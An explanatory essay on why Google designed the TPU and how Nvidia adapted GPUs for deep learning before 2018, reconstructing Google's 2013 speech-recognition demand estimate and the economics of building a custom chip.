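# Google's and Nvidia's hardware bets on deep learning before 2018

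## What is a hardware bet on deep learning, and what can it reveal?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task, such as recognising speech or labelling photographs, from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The programs are deep neural networks, and they need far more arithmetic than most software. In 2013 Google began to design its own chip for that arithmetic. Around the same time Nvidia, until then known mainly for graphics chips, adapted first its software and then its hardware for the same purpose. These were bets in the sense that both companies committed money before they could know how much deep learning anyone would want to run.

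A hardware bet on deep learning is evidence of what the people behind it expected. The evidence is hard to interpret because a company can want more computing for several reasons, and those reasons go with very different views of where AI was heading. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly what neural networks compute, which processors can do that work, and why the choice of processor became urgent when it did.

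### The arithmetic of a neural network

A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces any negative result with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. An engineer chooses the number and type of layers. Training is the computation that sets the weights from data. Inference is running the trained network to answer a request, such as transcribing a spoken query. Training takes days and one inference takes milliseconds, according to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, an article on Google's chip. But inference runs every time somebody uses the network, so a popular service can use more computing for inference than for training.

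*An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) uses a small example with three inputs and two units. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the first unit has the weights 0.5, −1 and 1, its sum is 0.5 − 2 + 3 = 1.5. If the second unit has the weights 1, 0 and −1, its sum is 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, which the function turns into 0. The layer needs six multiplications, one for each weight. If the weights are arranged in a matrix with two rows and three columns, the whole calculation before the function is applied is the multiplication of that matrix by the list of inputs.

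As layers get bigger, the multiplications grow faster than the rest of the work. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units takes a million multiplications, but the function at the end runs only 1,000 times. Sato and Young report that six typical networks in Google's services in July 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each. The same pattern holds when units don't take every input. In *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, Warden (2015) looked at AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Some of its layers are "convolutional", meaning that each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and these layers also run as matrix multiplication (GEMM is the name of the standard routine for it).

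In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed the training of one layer of BERT, a language network, on Nvidia GPUs. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Most of the remaining time went on small operations that were limited by the speed of moving data from memory. These GPUs already had special circuits for multiplying matrices, so multiplication presumably took a larger share of the time on the processors of 2013. Still, the result illustrates why a chip that only multiplies faster will eventually run into another limit.

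### Four kinds of processor

Chip designers trade flexibility against efficiency. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in every server, is at the flexible end because it can run any program. To do so, it must fetch each instruction, find the right numbers, perform the operation and store the result. The steps other than the operation itself need circuitry that uses power and takes up space on the chip. In matrix multiplication, these other steps use more energy than the arithmetic, as Jouppi (2025), who led the design of Google's chip, points out in *Architectures for the AI Era*. According to Hennessy and Patterson (2019) in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, reading from even a small memory on the chip takes about 200 times as much energy as adding two whole numbers.

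A GPU gives up some of that flexibility to do many operations at once. Its makers built it for graphics, which repeat the same calculation for millions of points on a screen. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare an Intel server CPU that performs 28 calculations in parallel with an Nvidia GPU that performs 3,584, at about a third of the clock speed. The GPU is much faster on work that splits into thousands of identical pieces, but slower when each step depends on the last. Programmers also have to write their software differently for a GPU, which Nvidia's CUDA platform was meant to make easier.

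The two remaining kinds of processor are FPGAs, which the user can rewire after manufacture, and ASICs, whose circuits the designer fixes beforehand for one kind of task. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) implemented the same set of designs in both. For plain logic, the FPGA versions took up about 35 times the area, were three to four times slower and drew about 14 times the power while switching. When designs could use the ready-made multipliers and memory blocks in modern FPGAs, the area gap fell to as little as 18 times, and Kuon and Rose thought that heavy use of these blocks might bring it below five. The area penalty may therefore be much smaller than 35 times for a neural network, which mostly does multiplication. In exchange for these penalties, the buyer of an FPGA avoids most of the cost of designing a chip and can change the design later.

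The ASIC costs the least per operation and the most to design. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC, but engineers can program it to run many different neural networks. Hennessy and Patterson would rather call such a chip a "domain-specific architecture" and keep "ASIC" for chips with a single function. Programmability made the TPU a smaller bet. A chip for one speech network would be worthless as soon as researchers found a better network, whereas the TPU's designers needed only neural networks in general to stay useful.

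However rigid the chip, the company must first pay to design it. Thompson and Spanuth put the design cost in 2018 at about $80 million for a specialised chip in the latest manufacturing technology, and about $30 million in an older one. The $30 million adds $30,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 1,000, but only $300 if it makes 100,000. The company has to decide whether to build the chip before it knows how many it will need. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, writing as the head of Google's AI research, estimates that it takes 18 to 24 months to design a chip, have it made and install it, and that the chip must then serve for at least three years to pay for itself. The designers must therefore guess what the field will look like two to five years ahead. If too few people use the networks, the company has paid for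 capacity it does not need, and if researchers turn to networks of a different shape, the chip may run them badly. A company that buys GPUs leaves much of this risk with the manufacturer, which can also spread the design cost over sales to gamers and scientists.

### Why waiting stopped working

Until the mid-2000s, a company with too much computing to do could often solve the problem by waiting for next year's CPUs. Two trends made this possible. Moore's law, which Gordon Moore proposed in 1965, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do its work) doubles every year or two. Dennard scaling, which the engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974, kept the extra transistors from overheating. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit where one did. Halving the voltage and current as well cuts each one's power to a quarter, since power is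 voltage times current. The four together then draw no more power than the one did, so the chip does more work without running hotter.

Dennard scaling failed first. Transistors kept shrinking, but engineers could not keep lowering their voltage and current without making them unreliable, so each new generation packed more heat into the same space. Jouppi and *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* both put the end at about 2004, while Hennessy and Patterson have the effect slowing markedly in 2007 and almost gone by 2012. The later dates seem to track measured power per square millimetre, and the earlier one seems to mark when manufacturers stopped trying to make a single processor ever faster and began putting several on one chip. Several processors help only where the work can be divided. If an eighth of a task has to run in sequence, the whole task can't run more than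 eight times faster, however many processors it uses. Most software has sequential parts like this, though matrix multiplication has very few.

Moore's law weakened more gradually. Hennessy and Patterson date the start of its slowdown to around 2000 and find that chips were about 15 times behind its prediction by 2018. They report that the yearly gain in CPU performance fell from 52% in the best period to about 3% at the end. Thompson and Spanuth, using United States government price statistics, report that performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013.

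This changed the case for special chips more than any advance in the chips themselves. If a special chip is ten times as fast as a CPU of the same price, CPUs improving at 48% a year catch up in about six years, and designers spend nearly two of those years getting the chip into service. At 8% a year, catching up takes about thirty years. Thompson and Spanuth include design costs in a similar comparison and find that the number of chips needed to justify a tenfold speed-up fell from about 167,000 to about 27,000. I trust the direction of that change more than the exact numbers.

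At 27,000 units, their formula implies that the special chip stays in service for about 46 years, because it compares one such chip with a series of CPUs that cost the same in total. The formula also leaves out electricity, which is a large expense in a data centre.

### Three beliefs behind a purchase

A company may want more computing for neural networks because it expects more people to use networks that already work. Google's 2013 projection about people talking to its search engine was of this kind. In such cases, the computing needed grows with the number of requests, even if the networks stay the same.

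A different expectation is that demand for computing will grow because bigger networks, trained on more data, keep giving better results, so researchers keep enlarging them. When explaining in 2019 why training takes many chips working together, Dean said that even if one chip could handle today's problem in reasonable time, researchers would often want to move on to a larger one. He had several years of results to look back on by then, so his explanation does not establish what anyone at Google thought in 2013.

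The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that enlarging networks, data and computing is the main route to general machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks. Someone can expect demand from larger models and still reject this hypothesis. For example, they might expect larger translation networks to translate better for years to come but never to do anything except translate.

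A firm can have good reason to buy hardware for deep learning without expecting larger models to work better. Suppose a firm transcribes telephone calls for hospitals, using a network that runs on 1,000 servers at $5,000 each, and new contracts will multiply the calls by ten. The firm would need another 9,000 ordinary servers, for $45 million. An ASIC would cost $30 million to design, but would let one server at the same price do the work of ten, so the firm would need only 900 new servers, for $4.5 million. The chip would save $10.5 million. It would still be the right purchase if the firm's engineers had tried a network twice the size, found that it made just as many mistakes, and therefore expected nothing from larger models. Nor would they need an opinion about general machine intelligence. Their main worry would be the number of calls. If calls only doubled, the firm would have spent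 more than $30 million when ordinary servers would have cost $5 million.

An outsider who saw only the chip could not distinguish this firm from one whose managers expected networks to grow a thousandfold. The hardware's purpose helps a little. Demand for running existing networks can fully explain a chip that only performs inference. A machine for training is weak evidence that a firm expected larger models, since a company with many products may just have many networks of the present size to train. Spending hardly helps to distinguish the second belief from the scaling hypothesis, because both call for the same machines. What the people involved wrote and said at the time is better evidence there.

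### Main events, 2006–2017

Most of the Google dates below come from Jouppi's slides and from *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), in which Google's engineers described their chip.

- 2006: Google engineers begin to discuss GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs for their data centres, and conclude that spare server capacity will do.
- 2011–2012: A small Google team builds DistBelief, software that spreads the training of one network over many machines, as Dean recounts.
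- 2012: AlexNet, running on GPUs, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest with 16.4% errors, against 25.8% for the best program of 2011.
- 2013: Google projects that speech recognition by neural networks could double the computing its data centres need, and starts the TPU project late in the year.
- October 2014: Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, present Nvidia's library of fast neural-network routines for GPUs.
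- Late 2014: With the first TPU in fabrication, Google decides to build a chip and a supercomputer for training.
- 2015: Google puts the first TPUs to work in its data centres.
- 2015–2017: Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than quadruples, by Thompson and Spanuth's account.
- 2016: Google announces the TPU to the public.
- April 2017: Jouppi and colleagues publish detailed measurements of the first TPU.
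- 2017: Google releases the second-generation TPU, which handles training as well as inference.

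## How did Google conclude that speech recognition could double its data centres?

Google's engineers first discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs into their data centres in 2006, and decided against all three. Jouppi and colleagues recall that only a few of Google's programs could have used special hardware, and that those could run "virtually for free" on spare capacity in servers Google already owned.

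A search engine company must own enough servers for its busiest hours, so many of them have little to do at other times. Using that spare capacity for other work costs little beyond electricity, so a special chip would save little money, even if the work runs very inefficiently on a CPU. That changes when the work outgrows the spare capacity and the company has to buy servers for it. Speech recognition also couldn't wait until the middle of the night, because someone who speaks to a phone expects an answer at once.

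### Neural networks enter the speech recogniser

A speech recogniser of around 2010 had two main parts. The first cut the sound into short overlapping frames, one starting every hundredth of a second, and estimated how well each frame fitted each of several thousand "states", which are small fragments of speech sound. The second searched for the sequence of words that best explained those estimates. Most systems used Gaussian mixture models, which describe each state as a blend of bell-shaped curves, to make the estimates, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), an overview by four research groups. Google's engineers replaced the mixture models with a deep neural network and kept the search for words.

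Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, measured the difference on Google's own services. They trained a network on about 5,800 hours of people speaking to their phones. In voice searches, the network got 12.3% of the words wrong, 23% fewer than the best mixture system, which got 16.0% wrong despite having learned from much more data. The network helped less on YouTube videos, where it cut the error rate by 9%, from 52.3% to 47.6%. Combining the two systems, with some extra tuning, lowered the error rate to 11.8% for voice searches and 46.2% for YouTube.

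Jouppi and colleagues later wrote of a 30% reduction in word error rate compared with traditional methods, the biggest gain in 20 years. Dean told a conference in January 2017 that Google's word error rate had fallen by more than 30% since 2012, and he credited neural networks (VentureBeat, 2017). The published voice-search results of 2012 support a cut of 23% to 26%, so the 30% probably includes later improvements. With either figure, the recogniser had become good enough that Google could expect people to use it more.

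### What one speaker cost

The better recogniser needed more arithmetic, for reasons Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao explained in 2011 in *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*. In a mixture model, each state has its own small set of numbers, and the recogniser needs scores for only about 25% to 30% of the states at any moment, so it can skip the rest. In a speech network like Google's, every weight before the last layer can affect every output, so the program has to use all of those weights for every frame, a hundred times a second. It can skip work only in the last layer, which held 55% of the weights in the network they tested. Each unit there belongs to a single state, so the program can leave out units for states the word search does not need.

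Vanhoucke and colleagues timed a Google speech network on an Intel server processor. The layer sizes they give imply about 29 million weights. A straightforward program needed 3.89 seconds to process one second of speech, far too slow for a live service. They then made a series of changes:

- With instructions that perform several multiplications at once, the time fell to 1.36 seconds.
- Storing most of the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, and using newer instructions suited to them, cut it to 0.47 seconds.
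- Processing a few frames together, so that the processor fetched each weight from memory less often, cut it to 0.36 seconds.
- Computing only those outputs of the last layer that the word search asked for brought it to about 0.21 seconds.

The complete recogniser, including the word search, then took at most 0.90 seconds per second of speech for nine recordings out of ten. A version that kept ordinary fractional numbers ("floating point") took up to 2.91 seconds. The faster version was no less accurate, getting 14.8% of words wrong against 14.9% for the floating-point version.

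Vanhoucke and colleagues recommended these techniques as "an effective alternative to the use of specialized hardware", which is close to what Google's engineers had concluded in 2006. A GPU did not clearly beat the CPU. It could process a second of speech in 0.02 seconds, but only when it handled 128 frames together, and one speaker takes 1.28 seconds to produce that many. When it processed one frame at a time, it took 0.49 seconds, slightly longer than the CPU.

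Jaitly and colleagues used the same techniques to run a larger network in real time on ordinary CPUs. Their stated worry was training. One pass through the voice-search data took about 321 hours on a single GPU, and the schedule they describe adds up to roughly 80 days. The computing needed for inference, by contrast, grew with use. Each second of speech took about 0.90 seconds of processor time, so every person talking to Google would keep a core, one of the several processing units on a CPU chip, almost fully busy. This was manageable while few people talked to their phones.

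### Three minutes a day

According to Jouppi and colleagues, the discussion of special hardware changed in 2013 because of a projection in which "people use voice search for 3 minutes a day using speech recognition DNNs" (deep neural networks). Google's data centres would have had to double to meet that demand, which would have been very expensive with conventional CPUs. Jouppi and colleagues don't give the number of people, the size of the network or the number of servers.

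*The Great A.I. Awakening* (The New York Times, 2016) gives the earliest of the other accounts. Dean was worried about what Google calls a "success disaster", in which a product works but the company cannot supply it to everyone who wants it. He roughly estimated that if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day, Google would need to "double or triple" its computing, and he presented this to executives in two slides. Dean recalled that it sounded scary because Google would have to put up new buildings.

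Later accounts differ on how many people the estimate covered. A WIRED article, *Google's TPU Chip Helped It Avoid Building Dozens of New Data Centers* (2017), also refers to every Android phone in the world. Dean recalled a smaller group, "hundreds of millions of people", in *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), a retrospective that Google published. He said their speech would have taken basically all the computing power Google had deployed.

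They also differ on the amount. In the June 2017 conference slides for *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) put the need at twice the whole fleet if Google used only CPUs. In an August version of the talk, Jouppi and colleagues put it at two to three times the fleet. If the fleet had to double, speech alone would need as many servers as everything else Google did in 2013, or twice as many if the fleet had to triple.

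The sources give conflicting dates, including two from Jouppi himself. In April 2017, Jouppi (2017) wrote in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* that the need had emerged "about six years ago", in about 2011. The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s TPU Architecture*, published the same month and based partly on an interview with him, placed it four years back, in 2013. Gartenberg's "just over a decade ago", from July 2024, fits 2012 or 2013. Jouppi's two dates may both be right if they refer to different events. The work of Vanhoucke and colleagues shows that Google's engineers were already concerned in 2011 with the computation needed to run speech networks. The calculation for the whole fleet more likely dates from 2013, since the chip project followed in late 2013, according to Jouppi (2024) in *ML*, or in 2014, according to the August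 2017 slides. If Dean had shown executives such an alarming number in 2011, it would be odd for them to wait two years or more before starting on a remedy.

These accounts are all recollections, and none reproduces Dean's two slides. The earliest dates from about three years after the event. By then Google had a successful chip to advertise, and the story explained why building it had been wise. Most of the accounts can be traced to Dean or Jouppi, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the three minutes and the "at least double" recur throughout, while the number of speakers is much less certain. The only evidence from the time is in the technical papers of 2011 and 2012, which record the size and speed of the speech networks.

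The Register's *Revealed* (2017) put the cost of doubling at $15 billion, an outside estimate that multiplies Google's 15 major sites by an assumed $1 billion each. It assumes that doubling the computing means doubling the number of sites, though a company might fit some of the extra servers into buildings it already has.

### Rebuilding the estimate

The published sizes and speeds of Google's speech networks let us check whether three minutes of speech per person a day could plausibly double the fleet. If 100 million people, a round number at the bottom of Dean's "hundreds of millions", each speak for 180 seconds a day, they produce 18 billion seconds of speech. Dividing that by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives an average of about 208,000 people speaking at once.

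The next step is the arithmetic per speaker. Dean, Corrado and colleagues, in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), describe a Google speech network with 440 inputs, four layers of 2,560 units and 8,192 outputs. The 440 inputs are 40 loudness measurements for each of 11 neighbouring frames. The number of weights is therefore

440 × 2,560 + 3 × 2,560 × 2,560 + 2,560 × 8,192 ≈ 42 million.

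The voice-search network of Jaitly and colleagues had almost the same shape. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per frame. With 42 million weights and 100 frames a second, processing one speaker's speech takes 42 million × 2 × 100 = 8.4 billion operations a second. For all 208,000 speakers, that is about 1.75 quadrillion (1.75 × 10¹⁵) operations a second.

Dividing that total by a server's top speed gives too small an answer. The Intel servers that Google used in 2015 had two processor chips, each capable of 2.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the division gives about 340 servers. No real program comes near that speed, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. The total also leaves out the search for words.

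The times measured in 2011 are a better basis. With a network of 29 million weights, the complete recogniser took up to 0.90 seconds to process each second of speech. A network of 42 million weights would add 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but most recordings took less than 0.90, so one core per speaker is a fair round figure. Most of the remaining inputs are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
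| Speech per user | 180 seconds a day | All the accounts |
| Users | 100 million | Assumed |
| Cores per speaker | 1 | Timings by Vanhoucke and colleagues, assuming that they used one core |
| Cores per server | 16 | Assumed; Dean and colleagues kept 16 cores busy per machine in 2012 |
| Load in the busiest hour | 3 times the average | Assumed |
| Highest safe load on a server | Half its capacity | Assumed, so that users do not have to wait |
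| Google's fleet in 2013 | 1 million servers | Assumed; Google gave few details of its data centres |

If people spoke evenly around the clock, speech recognition would need 208,000 cores, or 13,000 servers. Tripling that for the busiest hour, then doubling it to keep half of each server's capacity free, gives 78,000 servers, about 8% of the assumed fleet. That would be expensive but far short of a doubling, and Google might have been able to run part of it on spare capacity.

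More users change the picture, and so does slower software. The last column below uses the floating-point recogniser, at 2.91 cores per speaker.

| Users | Average number speaking at once | Extra servers, fast 8-bit code | Extra servers, floating-point code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 208,000 | 78,000 | 227,000 |
| 300 million | 625,000 | 234,000 | 682,000 |
| 1 billion | 2.1 million | 781,000 | 2.3 million |
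| 2 billion | 4.2 million | 1.6 million | 4.5 million |

On these assumptions, Google would need another million servers to serve about 1.3 billion users with the fast code, or about 440 million with the floating-point code. So "everyone with an Android phone" and "hundreds of millions of people" could both imply a doubling, depending on which software Dean had in mind. The 2 billion row is an upper limit for the Android version, since Android reached 2 billion monthly active devices only in 2017, according to Google's *Making AI work for everyone*. With the fast code, serving 2 billion users would mean adding 1.6 times the assumed fleet, an increase between doubling and tripling.

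The claim that speech recognition could double Google's data centres is much harder to reconcile with 100 million users. Even if Google had only 500,000 servers and used the floating-point code, the load in the busiest hour would have to be nearly seven times the average for speech recognition to need another 500,000.

Newer servers would also have made the problem smaller. The 2017 slides include timings for a Google network with 20 million weights on 2015 Intel chips. One chip could run it 5,482 times a second while keeping response times to about 7 milliseconds. A server with two such chips could therefore run a 42-million-weight network about 5,200 times a second, enough for 52 speakers if the word search is left out. With the same allowances for busy hours and spare capacity, a billion users would need about 240,000 servers, a quarter of the assumed fleet. In 2013 Google could not yet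 buy these chips, and it presumably still ran many servers that were several years old.

The reconstruction can't show which inputs Dean used. Google's fleet may have been half or twice the assumed size, and the allowance for busy hours could easily be off by a factor of two as well. But the reconstruction makes the claim believable for a service with at least several hundred million users, running on the CPUs and software of the time. A modest change in any one input moves the answer between "double" and "triple", which explains how colleagues could remember either.

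### A scenario about use

Jouppi and colleagues call the calculation a "projection" in their paper but a "scenario" in their August slides, as Jouppi did in his own article of April 2017. "Scenario" fits better, because Dean's argument, as The New York Times reported it, began with "if", and none of the accounts suggests that he had evidence people would soon talk to their phones for three minutes a day. The Register dropped the condition and wrote that machine learning would force Google to double its data centres. The executives faced a risk that the new recogniser would become so popular that Google could not run it at an acceptable cost.

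The calculation was hypothetical only in what it assumed about users' behaviour. It didn't assume a better or larger network, because Google's existing networks already worked well enough and needed enough computation for heavy use to be a problem. A planner who expected networks to grow could have included that growth in the calculation, but none of the accounts mentions this. With ten times as many weights, the neural-network part of the work would need roughly ten times as many servers, and even 100 million users would then have been a serious problem.

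In 2012 Dean and his colleagues had written that increasing the number of training examples or weights could "drastically improve" accuracy. But his warning to the executives did not depend on networks getting larger. Even if Google's speech network had stayed at its 2012 size, three minutes of speech recognition a day would have required just as much computation.

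## Why did Google design a chip instead of buying GPUs?

To prepare for a surge in speech recognition, Google could add CPU servers like those it already ran, put Nvidia's GPUs in its servers, program FPGAs to run neural networks, or design an ASIC. It chose the ASIC, although GPUs and FPGAs would have been ready sooner and Google had never designed a processor.

### The four options

CPUs were the safest choice technically. The speech software already ran on them, and if few people talked to their phones, Google could give the servers other work. The objection was cost. In *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, Ross, an engineer who worked on the first TPU, estimates that enough CPUs for speech alone would have cost $20 billion to $40 billion, assuming 20 to 40 new data centres at $1 billion each. The estimate is rough, like The Register's $15 billion, and Ross was recalling it about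 a decade later.

Nvidia's GPUs were already on sale and had well-developed software, and Google did buy them to train networks. GPUs were less suited to answering users because they are fast only on large batches, as the speech tests of 2011 had shown. When Jouppi and colleagues later compared servers from 2015, a GPU server did only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much work per watt as a CPU server, depending on how they averaged the results for different networks. They used power as a stand-in for total cost of ownership because the two tend to be correlated and Google keeps its prices secret.

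A server with eight GPU chips also needed power and cooling for up to 1,838 watts, compared with 504 watts for a CPU server. Jouppi told The Next Platform that Google needed cheap, low-power hardware because it had to spread the work geographically. For example, the data centre in Singapore has to handle voice searches made there.

The team tried FPGAs, the quicker route, before settling on an ASIC. Jouppi explained in *Google's TPU Chip Helped It Avoid Building Dozens of New Data Centers* that, by the team's analysis, an FPGA "wouldn't be any faster than a GPU". *Domain-Specific Architectures* (2019), a chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, gives the same reason for dropping FPGAs and adds that the designers expected an ASIC to match or beat a GPU's speed while using much less power. Patterson worked on the TPU paper at Google, so the textbook isn't an independent source.

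Google still found a use for the FPGA. According to *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*, a history of the chip, Google put one into its data centres six months before the ASIC was ready, as a "pipe cleaner" for deploying a new accelerator (a processor that takes over one kind of work from the CPU). Engineers could then find problems with installing and running such a device before the ASIC arrived.

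Microsoft was considering accelerators at the same time and chose FPGAs. *Domain-Specific Architectures* explains that Microsoft wanted to keep its servers alike so it could move work freely between them, and an ASIC that helped only some programs on some servers would have made them differ. Google had less uniformity to lose because some of its servers already contained GPUs.

Google may also have wanted to avoid depending on one supplier for GPUs. *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* argues that relying on Nvidia alone for hardware so important to Google's plans would have been risky. This is the author's own reasoning, however, and Jouppi and colleagues don't mention such a motive when they explain how the project began. Even with its own chip, Google still needed LSI Corporation, a chip firm that is now part of Broadcom, to turn the design into silicon, and it still needed GPUs for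 training.

Price may have been the more practical worry about suppliers. *Tensor Processing Unit*, a 2017 post by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, predicts that cloud companies will move more work to custom chips, partly because one existing part is very expensive and partly because the companies now need enough chips to justify them. The post came from a competitor's employee four years after Google's decision, so it shows only that the argument was natural for a company of Google's size.

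### The tenfold target

The team aimed to improve cost-performance, the amount of work per dollar, tenfold. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the comparison was with GPUs. Jouppi is less specific in his 2025 slides, where he credits the chip with more than ten times the performance per total cost of ownership of "contemporary alternatives", which could include CPUs.

The choice of baseline makes some difference. If a GPU server does 1.2 to 2.1 times as much work for the money as a CPU server, a tenfold gain over GPUs is 12 to 21 times over CPUs, while a tenfold gain over CPUs is only about five to eight times over GPUs. GPUs are the more likely baseline because the 2017 paper names them and is closer to the events.

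Google's target of a tenfold gain makes more sense as a safety margin than as a requirement for saving money. A chip that halved the cost of each request would already save 50% of the bill, and one that cut it to a tenth would save 90%. But GPUs would improve while Google's engineers worked, and the finished chip might fall short of its design. Programmers would also have to adapt their software to it. Ross later applied this logic at Groq, the chip company he founded. He reasoned that nobody would switch to a radically different chip for a 15% gain, so his would have to be five to ten times better.

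### Fifteen months

Google designed the chip, had it made and deployed it in 15 months. Dean later estimated that such a project takes 18 to 24 months. The engineers saved time mainly by avoiding anything difficult that wasn't necessary.

Google's engineers chose a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, which was no longer the newest; Intel made its 2015 server CPUs in a finer, 22-nanometre process. An older process fits fewer transistors into the same area, but its manufacturers have already found and fixed its faults. The engineers ran the chip at 700 million clock ticks a second, less than a third of the speed of Intel's CPU. Each signal has to reach its destination before the next tick, which gives it about 1.4 billionths of a second on Google's chip and 0.4 on the CPU. With the extra time, far fewer paths through the circuit need redesigning. *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* quotes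 a retrospective in which members of the team say both choices helped, as did the work of the people who installed the chips.

The TPU was a card that plugged into Google's existing servers, as a GPU does. Jouppi and colleagues explain that building it more tightly into a CPU system would have raised the risk of delay. The server sent the chip its instructions, so the designers could leave out the circuits a processor normally needs to fetch its own. Control circuits took up just 2% of the chip. For multiplication, the team used a systolic array, a grid in which each multiplier passes numbers directly to its neighbours instead of sending them back to memory. Researchers had described systolic arrays in 1978.

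The project was less orderly than these choices suggest. Jouppi, who joined Google in late 2013, told The Next Platform that the company was "hiring the team as we were building the chip". Even so, the first version of the chip worked well enough to ship without corrections. When it announced the chip in 2016, Google said that applications were running on it in the data centres within 22 days of the first tests.

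The designers left features out of the chip to finish it sooner. It had no circuits for skipping multiplications by zero, which are common in many networks. It also lacked many power-saving features, so when it ran one image network at a tenth of its full load, it still drew 88% of its full power. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that, with more time, they could have used the faster type of memory found on GPUs and made the chip roughly two to three times as fast. The team evidently thought an adequate chip in 2015 would be more useful to Google than a better one later.

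### A side project or a high priority?

Jouppi and colleagues write that, in response to the 2013 projection, Google "started a high-priority project" to produce an ASIC quickly. Ross remembers a humbler beginning. He says his main job was testing Google's advertising systems, and that he worked with the speech team every night. The team bought him some hardware, and a vice-president paid for the project out of leftover money that he called his "slush fund".

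Ross says two other groups at Google were also trying to build AI accelerators, using more conventional approaches. One was led by a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Nobody expected Ross's project to succeed, he says, which left him free to try unusual ideas. After it succeeded, he says, Google brought in "adult supervision".

The two accounts may describe different stages of the same work. Ross dates the start to 2012, before the projection, and he could have been experimenting in the evenings a year before executives gave the work a budget and a deadline. Other evidence fits parts of his story. He co-wrote the 2017 paper. The Next Platform reports that Google was considering several options for an inference chip when Jouppi arrived, and *Domain-Specific Architectures* says the project began with FPGAs, which one engineer with a small budget could buy and program.

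But Ross is the only source for the slush fund and the two rival projects. He was speaking as the head of Groq, which sells chips for inference and whose reputation benefits from a story in which he invented the TPU at night. He also recalls that Google's speech network transcribed better than people did, but the published system of 2012 still got about one word in eight wrong. Google's version is also biased, since Google had little reason to dwell on internal rivalries or on who had the idea first in a paper with more than 70 authors.

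If Ross is broadly right, Google spent a little on several attempts and paid for a full design only after seeing which looked promising. By the time executives had to approve most of the cost, they would have known more about whether the chip could work, but they would have learned little about whether people were going to talk to their phones.

### How likely did the demand have to be?

A simple calculation can show how confident Google's executives needed to be. Suppose that serving the expected demand with existing hardware would cost C dollars a year, and that a special chip would divide this cost by k. The chip would then save C(1 − 1/k) dollars a year, or C(1 − 1/k)T dollars over T years of service.

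Google has to pay the design cost, N, whether or not the demand appears. It can order most of the chips later, once it sees how many it needs. If p is the probability that the demand appears, the chip is worth designing when

p × C(1 − 1/k)T > N, or p > N / (C(1 − 1/k)T).

Google has published none of these numbers, so these values are illustrative. Let C be $1 billion, k be 10, T be three years and N be $100 million. The chip would save $900 million a year, or $2.7 billion over three years, and $100 million is 3.7% of that. On these figures, the project was worth starting if the demand had at least about a 4% chance of appearing.

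The assumed serving cost is probably too low for the scenario that worried Dean. The Register's $15 billion for new data centres, spread evenly over 15 years, comes to $1 billion a year, excluding electricity. The assumed design cost is probably too high. *Domain-Specific Architectures* calls it a fallacy that a custom chip costs $100 million to design. It cites a survey-based estimate of $50 million from an author whose own company had spent only $2 million.

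*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the cost of a deep-learning ASIC in a 28-nanometre process at $4.3 million. That is surely too low for Google, because the model assumes a small team and little software. If 70 engineers cost $400,000 a year each and all worked on the TPU for 15 months, their time alone would cost $35 million. With a design cost of $50 million, the threshold falls to about 1.9%.

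GPUs are a tougher comparison, because Google could have bought them instead of CPUs as demand grew. If GPUs served the same requests at half the cost of CPUs, which is near the top of the range Google measured, C would be $500 million. A chip ten times better than a GPU would then save $450 million a year, and the threshold would double to 7.4%.

The table gives some less favourable cases as well, all with a design cost of $100 million and three years of service.

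| Alternative to the ASIC | Its cost per year | Gain from the ASIC (k) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | $1 billion | 10 | 3.7% |
| GPUs at half the cost of CPUs | $500 million | 10 | 7.4% |
| Better GPUs at a quarter of the cost of CPUs | $250 million | 2 | 27% |
| CPUs, with a tenth of the demand | $100 million | 10 | 37% |
| GPUs at half the cost of CPUs, with a tenth of the demand | $50 million | 10 | 74% |

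Better GPUs were a real risk. The Register quotes a comparison by Justin Johnson, then a doctoral student at Stanford, in which the TPU was only about 1.9 times as fast as a newer Nvidia GPU, though still 6.5 times as energy-efficient. Had such GPUs been available in 2013, Google would have needed much more confidence in the demand to justify designing a chip. In the last two rows, the size of the possible demand matters even more. A company a tenth of Google's size, with the same engineers and the same belief in speech recognition, could still have been right to buy GPUs.

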